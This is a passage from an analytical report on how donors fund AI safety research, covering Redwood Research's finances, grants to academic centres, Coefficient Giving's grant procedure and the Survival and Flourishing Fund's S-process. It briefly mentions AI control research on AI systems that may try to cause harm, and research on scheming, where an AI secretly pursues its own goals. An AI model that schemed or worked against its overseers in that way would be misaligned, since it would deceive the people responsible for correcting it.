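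The formal entry requirements are also lower. Doctoral programmes ask for a degree and references, and the leading ones usually expect research experience. BlueDot's application takes about 45 minutes, and the German investor Jan Beckers's fund considers people at any stage of their career. Money can still be hard to get. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new scheme run from Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them, fewer than 6%.

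Academia offers more security, even early in a career. An American doctoral student with five years of guaranteed funding is funded for longer than Redwood is by its latest grant. The doctorate is also useful outside AI safety if the student loses interest or the field shrinks. EA Funds lists a PhD among the "safer options" that applicants may have to choose when a grant doesn't arrive in time.

Whether the faster route is better depends largely on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in three years, a student who starts a doctorate today may not finish in time to contribute much. If it takes twenty, the student could become a professor and train others for much of that time, whereas a researcher at a non-profit might need their funding renewed seven or more times. People who spend a few years at a non-profit can still take a doctorate afterwards.

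### Redwood Research's income

Redwood is an example of an organisation that depends on a few donors. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to Redwood in 2021, the year Redwood was founded, totalling $9.42 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of that money, lists only two, worth $8.79 million. It may have published its page before the other two grants were made, or another donor may have covered them. Both list $10.7 million over eighteen months for 2022 and $5.3 million for 2023. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the total for the three years is $25.42 million.

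| Year | Open Philanthropy awards ($m) | All contributions received ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 9.42 | 13.90 | 2.34 | 11.56 |
| 2022 | 10.70 | 11.97 | 12.76 | 10.85 |
| 2023 | 5.30 | 9.40 | 12.59 | 8.30 |
| 2024 | – | 0.01 | 2.92 | 6.50 |

The last three columns come from Redwood's tax filings. Redwood had other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it nearly $1.3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

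The July 2026 dataset of AI safety events also lists a $6.6 million grant from the FTX Future Fund to Redwood in July 2022. This figure is less certain than Open Philanthropy's because it does not come from the funder's own records. That grant and Open Philanthropy's awards for 2022 and 2023 total $22.6 million, but Redwood's tax filings report only $21.4 million in contributions from all donors in those two years, and almost nothing in 2024. At least $1.2 million of the awards is therefore missing from the reported contributions. FTX may not have paid in full, or Redwood may have entered some of the money elsewhere in its accounts, but the yearly totals don't show which.

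Redwood saved most of its first year's income, then spent more than it received in each of the next three years. By December 2022 it had 38 employees, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data. Its spending fell by more than three-quarters in 2024, and it had about ten technical staff in the September 2025 count. Part of this fall is probably due to Constellation, an office shared by people working on AI safety, becoming a separate organisation. Redwood's payroll included Constellation's head of operations in 2022, while the 2025 count lists Constellation separately, with 18 staff. But the filings also show that at least four of Redwood's technical staff left during 2023.

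In 2024 Redwood received $9,659 in contributions, less than a typical monthly salary for its staff, and paid for almost everything from reserves. Its net assets fell by only $1.8 million despite a $2.9 million deficit, so there must have been some other adjustment. At the end of the year it held $6.5 million, enough to operate for about 27 months at that year's rate of spending (its "runway"). A year earlier, when it was spending much more, its runway was only eight months.

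In September 2026, Coefficient announced a two-year grant to Redwood of more than $70 million, though it had not added the grant to its public database by November. The grant would provide more than $35 million a year, nearly three times what Redwood spent in its most expensive year and twelve times what it spent in 2024. If Redwood's spending grows to match, reserves the size of those it held at the end of 2024 would last a little over two months. A larger Redwood could do much more research, but would find it much harder to get through another year without donations.

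Another non-profit, FAR.AI, has spread this risk across more funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters for its 2025 funding: Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These sources still overlap somewhat, because Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown centre's launch.

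### What general support allows

All the Open Philanthropy grants to Redwood from 2021 to 2023 were for general support, so Redwood could spend them as it saw fit. Coefficient did not specify in its announcement whether the 2026 grant was also for general support. A project grant pays for agreed work, and the recipient normally needs the donor's permission to use the money for anything else. The Foresight Institute's recent grants for AI and science, for example, capped overheads at 10% and required grantees to make their work open source.

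The freedom to save probably mattered most to Redwood. An organisation funded by project grants has to spend each grant on its project, so it may complete every project successfully and still have no money left when the last grant ends. Redwood could keep most of its 2021 income and draw on it for years. If its grants had covered only specified projects, it would have had to find new money in 2024 or close.

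General support also lets an organisation change direction. By 2023 Redwood had drawn up a research programme on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood's leaders could move staff to that work without asking a donor to rewrite a contract. And general support pays for things that are hard to present as a project, such as accountants, rent, or a salary for someone who has dropped a failed idea and hasn't yet found a better one.

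Donors who give general support give up some control. They can't easily say which results their money bought, and they have to trust the people in charge. Open Philanthropy knew Redwood's leaders well. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and stayed on its board until November 2023. An applicant without such connections may find it harder to get unrestricted money. General support also expires like any other grant. It gives an organisation flexibility, but an organisation that spends it all as it arrives has no reserves if its funding stops.

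### The missing permanent posts

Donors have met most of the needs that Frickel and Gross describe, but not secure employment. They pay people to work on AI safety full time, often before any established employer would. They have also paid for offices, training programmes and smaller things such as a $72,000 retreat for the winners of a research contest. Less eminent members of the movement can now earn a living running these programmes, work that professors in an academic field often do in their spare time.

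The field still has few of the secure academic posts that Frickel and Gross considered essential. The 2025 technical list includes sixteen university groups. Most people in such groups are students or postdoctoral researchers, so the groups probably have a few dozen permanent posts at most. The list undercounts academics, but even twice as many posts would be few for a field of 1,100 people. Non-profits cannot award doctorates, so anyone who wants one still needs a university supervisor.

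Donors could pay for permanent posts. In 2022 Redwood spent about $336,000 per employee, including the cost of the shared office. At that rate, $70 million would employ about 104 people for two years. If Redwood invested the money and spent 4% of it each year, a common rule for endowments, it could employ about eight people indefinitely. Coefficient thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and if so, employing 104 people now is much more valuable than employing eight indefinitely. Spending the money now would look worse if AI progress slowed and donors lost interest, because few posts in the field could continue without their support.

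Individual researchers may be more secure than their jobs, because they can move between organisations, as McCarthy and Zald expected, or go to companies, which works well when employers fail one at a time. But Redwood, Kairos, BlueDot and Epoch AI all have large grants from Coefficient that end within about three years, and if Coefficient declined to renew them, the staff of all four would be looking for work at the same time.

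## How donors sought academic standing for the field

Frickel and Gross count prestige among the resources a movement needs. Academic prestige comes from other academics, who confer it when they cite a paper, accept it at a conference, vote for a job candidate or send a good student to work with a colleague. A movement that paid for citations or votes would lose whatever respect it had, so donors can only pay for conditions in which researchers might earn respect, such as salaries, time, students and a university affiliation.

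In *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008), the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen described how new fields earn academic standing. They studied strategic management, which grew out of a business school course. Its founders wanted it to join the established disciplines, so they needed the approval of scholars in those disciplines. Hambrick and Chen divide the work of gaining acceptance into three parts. Differentiation means showing that the field studies something important that others neglect. Mobilisation means gathering people and resources and creating places to meet and publish. Legitimacy building means persuading established scholars that the work is good and adopting standards they already respect.

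Money helps most with mobilisation and less with the other two, which can also conflict. Researchers who stress how unusual AI safety is may look like outsiders, but if they present it as ordinary machine learning, they have trouble explaining why it needs its own academic posts.

### University centres

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to support its launch, hoping that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

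Russell already had the standing that the field lacked. He had co-written the leading AI textbook and had been warning publicly about highly capable AI since 2014, so Open Philanthropy did not have to change his mind. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) names seven other professors, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, who joined Russell, and lists the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute as funders. In effect, Open Philanthropy used the professors' prestige to give the field standing and paid for students to work with them.

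Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a five-year renewal of $11.96 million, which brought the total to $17.7 million and more than doubled the annual rate of funding. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who earned his doctorate under Russell, is now a professor at MIT and supervises his own students.

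In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about ten times as much as its first grant to CHAI. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency, and he left for a White House post in 2021. The centre has earned its standing mostly among officials. Much of its work is about computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China, so its success is weak evidence of whether computer scientists accept AI safety.

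### Students and new professors

Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students through an AI fellowship in 2018. At least two of the first class of seven students became professors, Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon and Chris Maddison at Toronto. A third, Noam Brown, went to OpenAI to work on models that reason through problems, work usually considered capabilities research. Open Philanthropy had picked unusually strong students, many of whom would have done well anyway, so the fellowship probably did more to put them in touch with safety researchers than to advance their careers.

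Donors can also support new professors, who need money to equip a laboratory and hire students. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered start-up funding to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job, as part of a roughly $40 million open call. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a decision within about two months of applying. They did not need to have worked on safety before.

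Such offers make it harder to treat hiring as a sign of peers' respect, since a department may prefer a candidate who brings money. Maksym Andriushchenko's peers, however, had chosen him before Coefficient awarded him $1 million. He joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany in September 2025 to build a safety group, and by December he had also won a European prize for his doctoral thesis, according to the institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. The institute may still have expected that donors would pay for such work.

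Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started a $10 million programme for academic safety research in 2025. According to Observer's *Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025), the programme chose more than two dozen researchers for grants of up to $500,000, and also offered computing power and access to AI models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent machine learning researchers, and Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. Both were already well respected, and their work on safety may make it easier for their students to choose the topic.

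### Working through public science funders

Winning a public research grant carries some prestige because other academics review the applications. The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes an attempt to combine private money with that kind of review. The agency planned to award $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

NSF staff ran the peer review, usually with three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and made the final decisions on awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read anonymised reviews, but had no vote. Their employees could not write letters of support for applicants. Researchers who won an award had to acknowledge both organisations and NSF in their publications.

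NSF also limited what counted as part of the subject, which Hambrick and Chen call differentiation. It would not fund projects that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, or research on defending systems against attackers. Its examples of dangerous behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what the AI safety movement calls misalignment.

The first awards went to more familiar work. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects, many of them on robots, power systems or self-driving vehicles. Only two were clearly about generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had given up its choice of projects in return for NSF's peer review, and the reviewers seem to have preferred research that academics already knew how to judge. The programme was to spend three dollars from other sources for every dollar Open Philanthropy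 contributed, but that would be a good return only if NSF would not have funded this research anyway.

Open Philanthropy also gave the US National Academies $309,441 to study machine learning in settings where failures could cause serious harm. The Academies' reports carry great weight with scientists and officials.

Several governments have since funded academic safety research themselves. Britain offered up to £8.5 million in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR used government money to fund ten one-year projects at $100,000 each, according to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, though paying two would leave little money for anything else.

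A newer American programme is better evidence that the movement's ideas have spread. According to a post on a grant-search company's blog, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), NSF and the military research agency DARPA are setting up a university forum on three subjects, including AI control. Redwood Research developed its AI control programme only about three years earlier, with private money. If the agencies use the term in the same sense, professors can now seek public grants to study an idea that came from a donor-funded non-profit.

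### Prizes and a Fields medallist

Donors have also offered prizes. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 for new safety tests in its SafeBench competition, with support from Schmidt Sciences. A cash prize can persuade researchers to try a problem, but its prestige depends on who judges it and who has won before. The Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics, comes with only 15,000 Canadian dollars. Mathematicians value it because few people have won it, 68 according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026).

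Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Hemmadi writes that he is on leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, but Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that he founded the institute instead of taking that job. Tsimerman and his co-founder, Andrew Critch of CHAI, are still looking for other donors.

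The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027, to work with AI researchers. The visitors will presumably keep their university posts, so Coefficient could involve people who already have secure jobs and students without paying for permanent positions. It would get much more for its money if they continued the work after returning to their departments.

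Tsimerman also offers mathematicians a problem to work on. According to Qubit, he told New Scientist that current safety practice amounts to asking a model to behave, checking that it does, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer strict procedures under which a model can't take certain actions until other conditions hold, though he admits that this is much easier to say than to do. Mathematicians are more likely to respect a question in that form than a general appeal to prevent catastrophe.

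Tsimerman's reputation in mathematics may not fully carry over to machine learning. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, who compared OpenAI's hire to making Lionel Messi a project manager. A Fields Medal will get mathematicians to listen, but machine learning researchers will want to see whether his methods work on real models.

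### Money and AI's own progress

By 2022 donors had paid for university centres and several classes of doctoral fellows, yet most academics still avoided the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. But she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia.

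The biggest change in between was in AI itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following spring Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began to warn of catastrophic risks. Both said the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. Bengio's grant from Schmidt Sciences came almost two years later, so it can't explain his change of view.

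Tsimerman describes his own decision similarly. He waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed, then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. Recent safety incidents also worried him. Other mathematicians were interested in AI safety before Coefficient paid for an institute. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* describes a six-week programme in late 2025, which the organisers held because many mathematicians wanted to contribute.

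But donors' money did influence what such people could do once they were interested. In 2025 Tsimerman and Critch wrote a paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. Nine years earlier, Open Philanthropy had helped to create the centre where Critch worked. Donors' money probably mattered to the NSF programme too, because NSF published its call less than three months after ChatGPT appeared and must have done most of the planning beforehand.

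Leading conferences now honour work from the donor-funded part of the field. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* won one of the best paper awards at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Several of its authors had worked through MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS. The award shows that reviewers will recognise good safety research, but not how often they accept it. Universities have been slower to recognise the field, and permanent academic posts in AI safety are still scarce.

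Student demand has grown much faster than Coefficient's AI safety giving. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, while Coefficient's giving grew less than eightfold between 2023 and 2025, even if the later figure includes more kinds of work. Some applicants surely came because donors were creating jobs, but it is hard to believe so many would have applied without progress in AI. That progress is probably also the main reason academics changed their minds after 2022. Money mattered more for what came next, because it had helped provide the supervisors, research questions and published results that the field could by then offer them.

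### The cost of working outside universities

The donors who funded university centres also helped researchers work outside universities. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient, argues that the field has lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Safety researchers can now train, find funding and publish without leaving a small community concentrated in London and the Bay Area. Friends and colleagues there often share assumptions, and may mistake agreement among themselves for evidence. This would be a problem even if donors had no influence on the research agenda.

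One problem is duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they pay too little attention to mainstream academic venues. Another is weak scrutiny. Christopher Summerfield, of Britain's AI Security Institute, and his co-authors compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. Researchers who hoped the apes would learn language read too much into their behaviour, and safety researchers who fear scheming could make the same mistake. Summerfield and his co-authors want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

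The field also misses out on some of the trust that people place in established science. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people in the movement, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. That may be a sensible way to keep discussion useful, but a hiring committee has no reason to count membership as a qualification.

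Defenders of this arrangement reply that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the most advanced models have changed. Peer review in machine learning is often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Few university laboratories can afford to train large models. Historically, most academics also regarded the field's researchers as fringe, so they could hardly have waited for departments to hire them.

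Researchers have good reason to post results early for speed, but they can still submit the same paper to a conference, as many machine learning academics do. Redwood posted its first paper on AI control in December 2023 and presented it at ICML seven months later. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual venues, and only the last has much to do with time: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to write the papers.

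## How the main donors decide what to fund

AI safety research published outside academic venues doesn't go through academic review. For much of the field, the people who decide whether to fund it are either the staff of Coefficient Giving or the evaluators who advise Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Both groups distribute other people's money. Coefficient's staff investigate each possible grant and then need approval from senior colleagues. SFF's evaluators don't have to agree with each other, because software combines their separate opinions into a list of grants.

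### Coefficient's investigations

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. First, a staff investigator finds a promising person or organisation, talks to them, and sends a short write-up to a manager or another senior colleague. This early review spares applicants from preparing detailed plans that are unlikely to be funded. The investigator then spends one to three months on the case, or four to six if it is complex. Applicants spend about 20 hours explaining the work, the difficulties they expect, and what they would do with grants of different sizes.

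At the third stage, the investigator sends a fuller write-up to a manager and the senior leadership, who usually approve or reject the grant within a week or two without contacting the applicant again. At the fourth stage, Coefficient recommends approved grants to the body that will pay for them. After payment, the investigator typically checks on progress every six months, and a renewal requires another investigation.

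Most of Coefficient's staff work for two entities that make no grants themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. At the fourth stage, the money can come from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), Coefficient's own public charity, or outside institutions such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Each funder does its own legal checks and could refuse, but more than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leaders have approved were funded. In most of the other cases, the applicant had asked to cancel or postpone the grant.

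Moskovitz and Tuna therefore have little need to overrule the staff on single grants, but they have more influence over which causes the staff can consider. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. An investigator who found an excellent project in one of those areas would have needed another donor to fund it.

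Some grants skip part of the procedure. Certain senior staff have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants that don't need the standard approval, and people who apply through an open call may go straight to the third stage. However, Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself and describes its open calls as occasional. It gives no figure for their share of its giving, but the roughly $40 million call for technical research in 2025 equalled about 11% of its AI safety commitments that year. Coefficient also takes applications for training programmes and events, so the total share awarded through applications was probably higher. Most of the money still depends on an investigator noticing someone, which favours people the staff already know or can easily hear about.

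Outsiders can rarely check the donors' reasoning. Open Philanthropy used to write in detail about every grant but now adds only basic information to a public database, and even that can be missing. Manifund notes that the $160 million grant to Resolution was still missing from the database more than three months after it was announced.

The procedure also takes a lot of staff time. Coefficient's two main public lists include 232 grants from 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and 43 of its grantmaking staff work on AI-focused teams. To commit $1 billion in 2026, those 43 people would have to average about $23 million each. They can do that by making larger grants, but a 20-hour application and a three-month investigation are hard to justify for a grant of $20,000.

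### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, where S stands for "simulation". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. For each round, the organisers and the donor invite a group of evaluators, called Recommenders. Twelve took part in 2025 and another twelve in 2026. Recommenders read applications part-time over several months and discuss them in meetings.

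According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each Recommender enters a marginal utility function for every application, estimating how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. The value usually falls as the grant grows. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a small group open, while the next $100,000 might pay for a useful but less urgent hire. The donor enters similar functions for the Recommenders, estimating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.

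The software combines these functions to simulate who would receive what. Recommenders argue about the results and revise their numbers, and the donor can adjust the final amounts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part in SFF four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders take turns giving money to the best opportunity left on their own list. If applicant j has received xⱼ so far and recommender i values the next dollar at vᵢⱼ(xⱼ), then on each turn recommender i gives to the applicant with the highest vᵢⱼ(xⱼ).

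Suppose a donor has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. A laboratory, a training course and a documentary have applied. Ana and Ben each score the value of giving each applicant another $10,000. A score falls by one point for every $10,000 the applicant has already received from either of them, but never below zero.

| Applicant | Ana's first score | Ben's first score | From Ana | From Ben | Total |
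|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory | 19 | 11 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Course | 14 | 8 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Documentary | 0 | 20 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Ana goes first and gives the laboratory $10,000 on each of her first five turns. By then her score for it has fallen to 14, the same as her score for the course, so she divides her other ten turns equally between the two. Ben starts with the documentary. By his last turn his score for it has dropped to 6, but Ana's gifts have reduced his scores for the laboratory and the course to 1 and 3, so he gives his last $10,000 to the documentary.

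The documentary receives half the money even though Ana thinks it worthless. If both evaluators had to support a grant, it would have received nothing. Averaging their scores would still give it $120,000, because Ana's zero only halves Ben's score. The donor has much more power over the result than Ana does. If he trusted her twice as much as Ben, she would direct $200,000 and the documentary would receive $100,000. If he gave Ben no weight, the documentary would receive nothing.

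Ben gains nothing by exaggerating. If he multiplied all his scores by ten, their order would stay the same and he would still have $150,000 to direct. An evaluator who wanted to game the process would do better to give a low score to a project that someone else was certain to fund, and save the money for other projects. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the process to some extent, but thinks everyone would notice.

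The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone is excited about, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. A committee that needs agreement tends to choose projects that nobody objects to. Unusual research often has a few enthusiasts and many doubters, as AI safety did for years.

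Real rounds show a similar pattern. In 2025, SFF divided its Recommenders into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, and published how much each group recommended. Of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI, $1.56 million came from the three Freedom Recommenders and $46,000 from the six Main Recommenders. The Freedom Recommenders also accounted for all of the $200,000 recommended for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. These are group totals, so they can't show whether one person was responsible.

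MIRI's result probably also reflects the rule that Recommenders can't direct money to an organisation when they have a conflict of interest. Two of the Main Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Other people can still fund such organisations, which makes it easier to use evaluators from a small field where many of the best-informed people run organisations that need grants.

SFF also gives weight to broader support by adding a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's functions. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI in 2025. But it directed only $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million, so most of the money followed individual people's opinions.

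### Speculation Grants

A full S-process round takes six to eight months. Applicants who can't wait may receive a Speculation Grant from one of about 40 "Speculators", each of whom has a grant budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. According to Manifund, the Speculators' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

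These grants work partly as advances. After a round ends, SFF counts each Speculation Grant towards the amount the Recommenders chose and adjusts the Speculators' budgets accordingly. Sometimes Speculators grant more than the Recommenders later choose. For example, the Center for AI Safety received about $434,000 in Speculation Grants before the Recommenders chose $289,000. Across the 2025 round, these differences totaled $0.59 million, which SFF had already paid out.

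A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. This figure is a poor guide to an applicant's chances, because applications without a Speculation Grant seldom reach evaluation. A Recommender can add such an application directly, but rarely does.

A single Speculator can therefore get a project funded quickly and considered for more money, much as a single regrantor could fund a project for the FTX Future Fund. But the Speculators are not independent of the donor, Tallinn. He or an SFF adviser chooses them, and they are supposed to consider his priorities as well as their own judgement.

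The later evaluation may not be very thorough. SFF only requires Recommenders to skim each application that has received a Speculation Grant. Mowshowitz (2025) recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked far more than the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. A Coefficient investigator, who has months for each case, should be better at finding problems that don't appear in the application.

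### The 2026 round

Tallinn and Moskovitz jointly funded SFF's 2026 main round. SFF had estimated that it would recommend between $14 million and $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations.

| Recommenders | 2025 estimate ($m) | 2025 result ($m) | 2026 estimate ($m) | 2026 result ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
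| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |
| **Total** | **10–20** | **34.33** | **14–28** | **63.13** |

Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the difference. Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate, although it was almost the same amount he gave in 2025. SFF has also underestimated its rounds for years. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that no round from 2019 to 2024 came in below its estimate, and every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded it. In the first half of 2023, SFF gave $21 million after estimating $10 million. Low estimates may help a donor avoid disappointing people, but they also discourage some people from applying or asking for more.

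The Freedom Track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directed $31.22 million, almost eight times the top of its estimate. SFF created the track in 2024 to look for ways of avoiding concentrations of authority and using AI to strengthen human freedom, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The money did not necessarily go to projects with that aim, because a track is a group of Recommenders, each of whom can fund any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications flagged for freedom received only $11.82 million from all tracks combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Recommenders' money went to applications not flagged for freedom. SFF kept the same estimate for 2026, even though the track had already far exceeded it.

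The most likely explanation for the Freedom Track's size is that one or both donors highly valued deferring to its Recommenders. Three of the twelve evaluators were on this track, and they directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each of the six Main Recommenders.

The round also ran into administrative trouble. Ethan Ashkie heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process. In a September update reported by Manifund, he admitted that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications the evaluators wanted to fund did not receive money through the company, which says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

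When people disagreed about whether a grant would do more good than harm, the company consulted a new panel of nine outside organisations. It asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company now says the panel only gives advice, and that earlier messages wrongly presented it as able to approve or veto grants.

The panel deals with a weakness in the method. In the worked example, Ana's score for the documentary is zero whether she thinks it is useless or expects it to do serious damage. She can try to persuade Ben, but she can't subtract from his support. This matters little if a bad project only wastes its own grant, but much more if it could damage the whole field's reputation or make violence more likely.

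Another problem is that panellists may have conflicts of interest. Of the four that SFF names, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation received recommendations for funding in 2025. The fourth, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, employs Critch, who sits on SFF's two-person board. Organisations that may seek SFF's money again have a reason to be careful about what they tell it, and some may be judging their competitors.

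SFF published the recommendations on 30 September and planned to pay the 2026 grants by the end of the year. On 3 October it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest. A year earlier SFF had recommended $258,000 for his research. The withdrawal means that applicants can't safely hire anyone based only on a published recommendation.

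### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons adapts the S-process for any number of donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation and the operator of LessWrong, launched it in July 2026. Donors can join or leave at any time and don't have to commit money in advance. They can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own, choose projects themselves, or combine these methods.

Evaluators and donors enter a "funding order", a list of payments in the order they would like them made, instead of drawing curves. Ana's scores amount to such a list: $50,000 for the laboratory, then alternating payments to the course and the laboratory. *Lightcone Commons*, the launch post, gives two rules for combining the lists. Participants fund what they value most, and when several want to fund the same thing, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving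 away $9 million and another $3 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000.

Cost-splitting is meant to prevent what *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier grant programme, calls "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund an organisation first, and the organisation can't plan in the meantime. With cost-splitting, a donor gains less by waiting because the others don't have to bear the full cost alone.

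Small applicants should also find the platform easier to use. SFF can't recommend money to an individual unless a charity agrees to receive it on that person's behalf. Lightcone Commons takes applications from individuals, companies and non-profits through a four-question form. Selected "direct grantors" can fund urgent projects immediately, and the next round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to the same project. The organisers hope to run monthly rounds.

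Lightcone Commons charges 3% on top of each grant for the platform and another 2% for the evaluators, with reductions for large donors. On a first round of about $45 million, the evaluators' share could come to $900,000. Evaluators earn more when donors send more money through them. This rewards good judgement if donors can recognise it, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like.

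The organisers first expected a round of $15 million to $25 million. They have since decided which projects to fund, according to Lightcone Commons. On 1 November its website listed six of the donors but gave amounts for only two, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, at about $2 million each. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the new platform had reduced the field's dependence on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

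Several of its evaluators have also had roles at other funders. Mowshowitz and Soares have served as SFF Recommenders. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is on Lightcone's list of fifteen and announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would evaluate grants for SFF in 2026. Habryka and Caleb Parikh helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant rejected by one funder may therefore be judged by several of the same people at the next.

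### Experience in philanthropy

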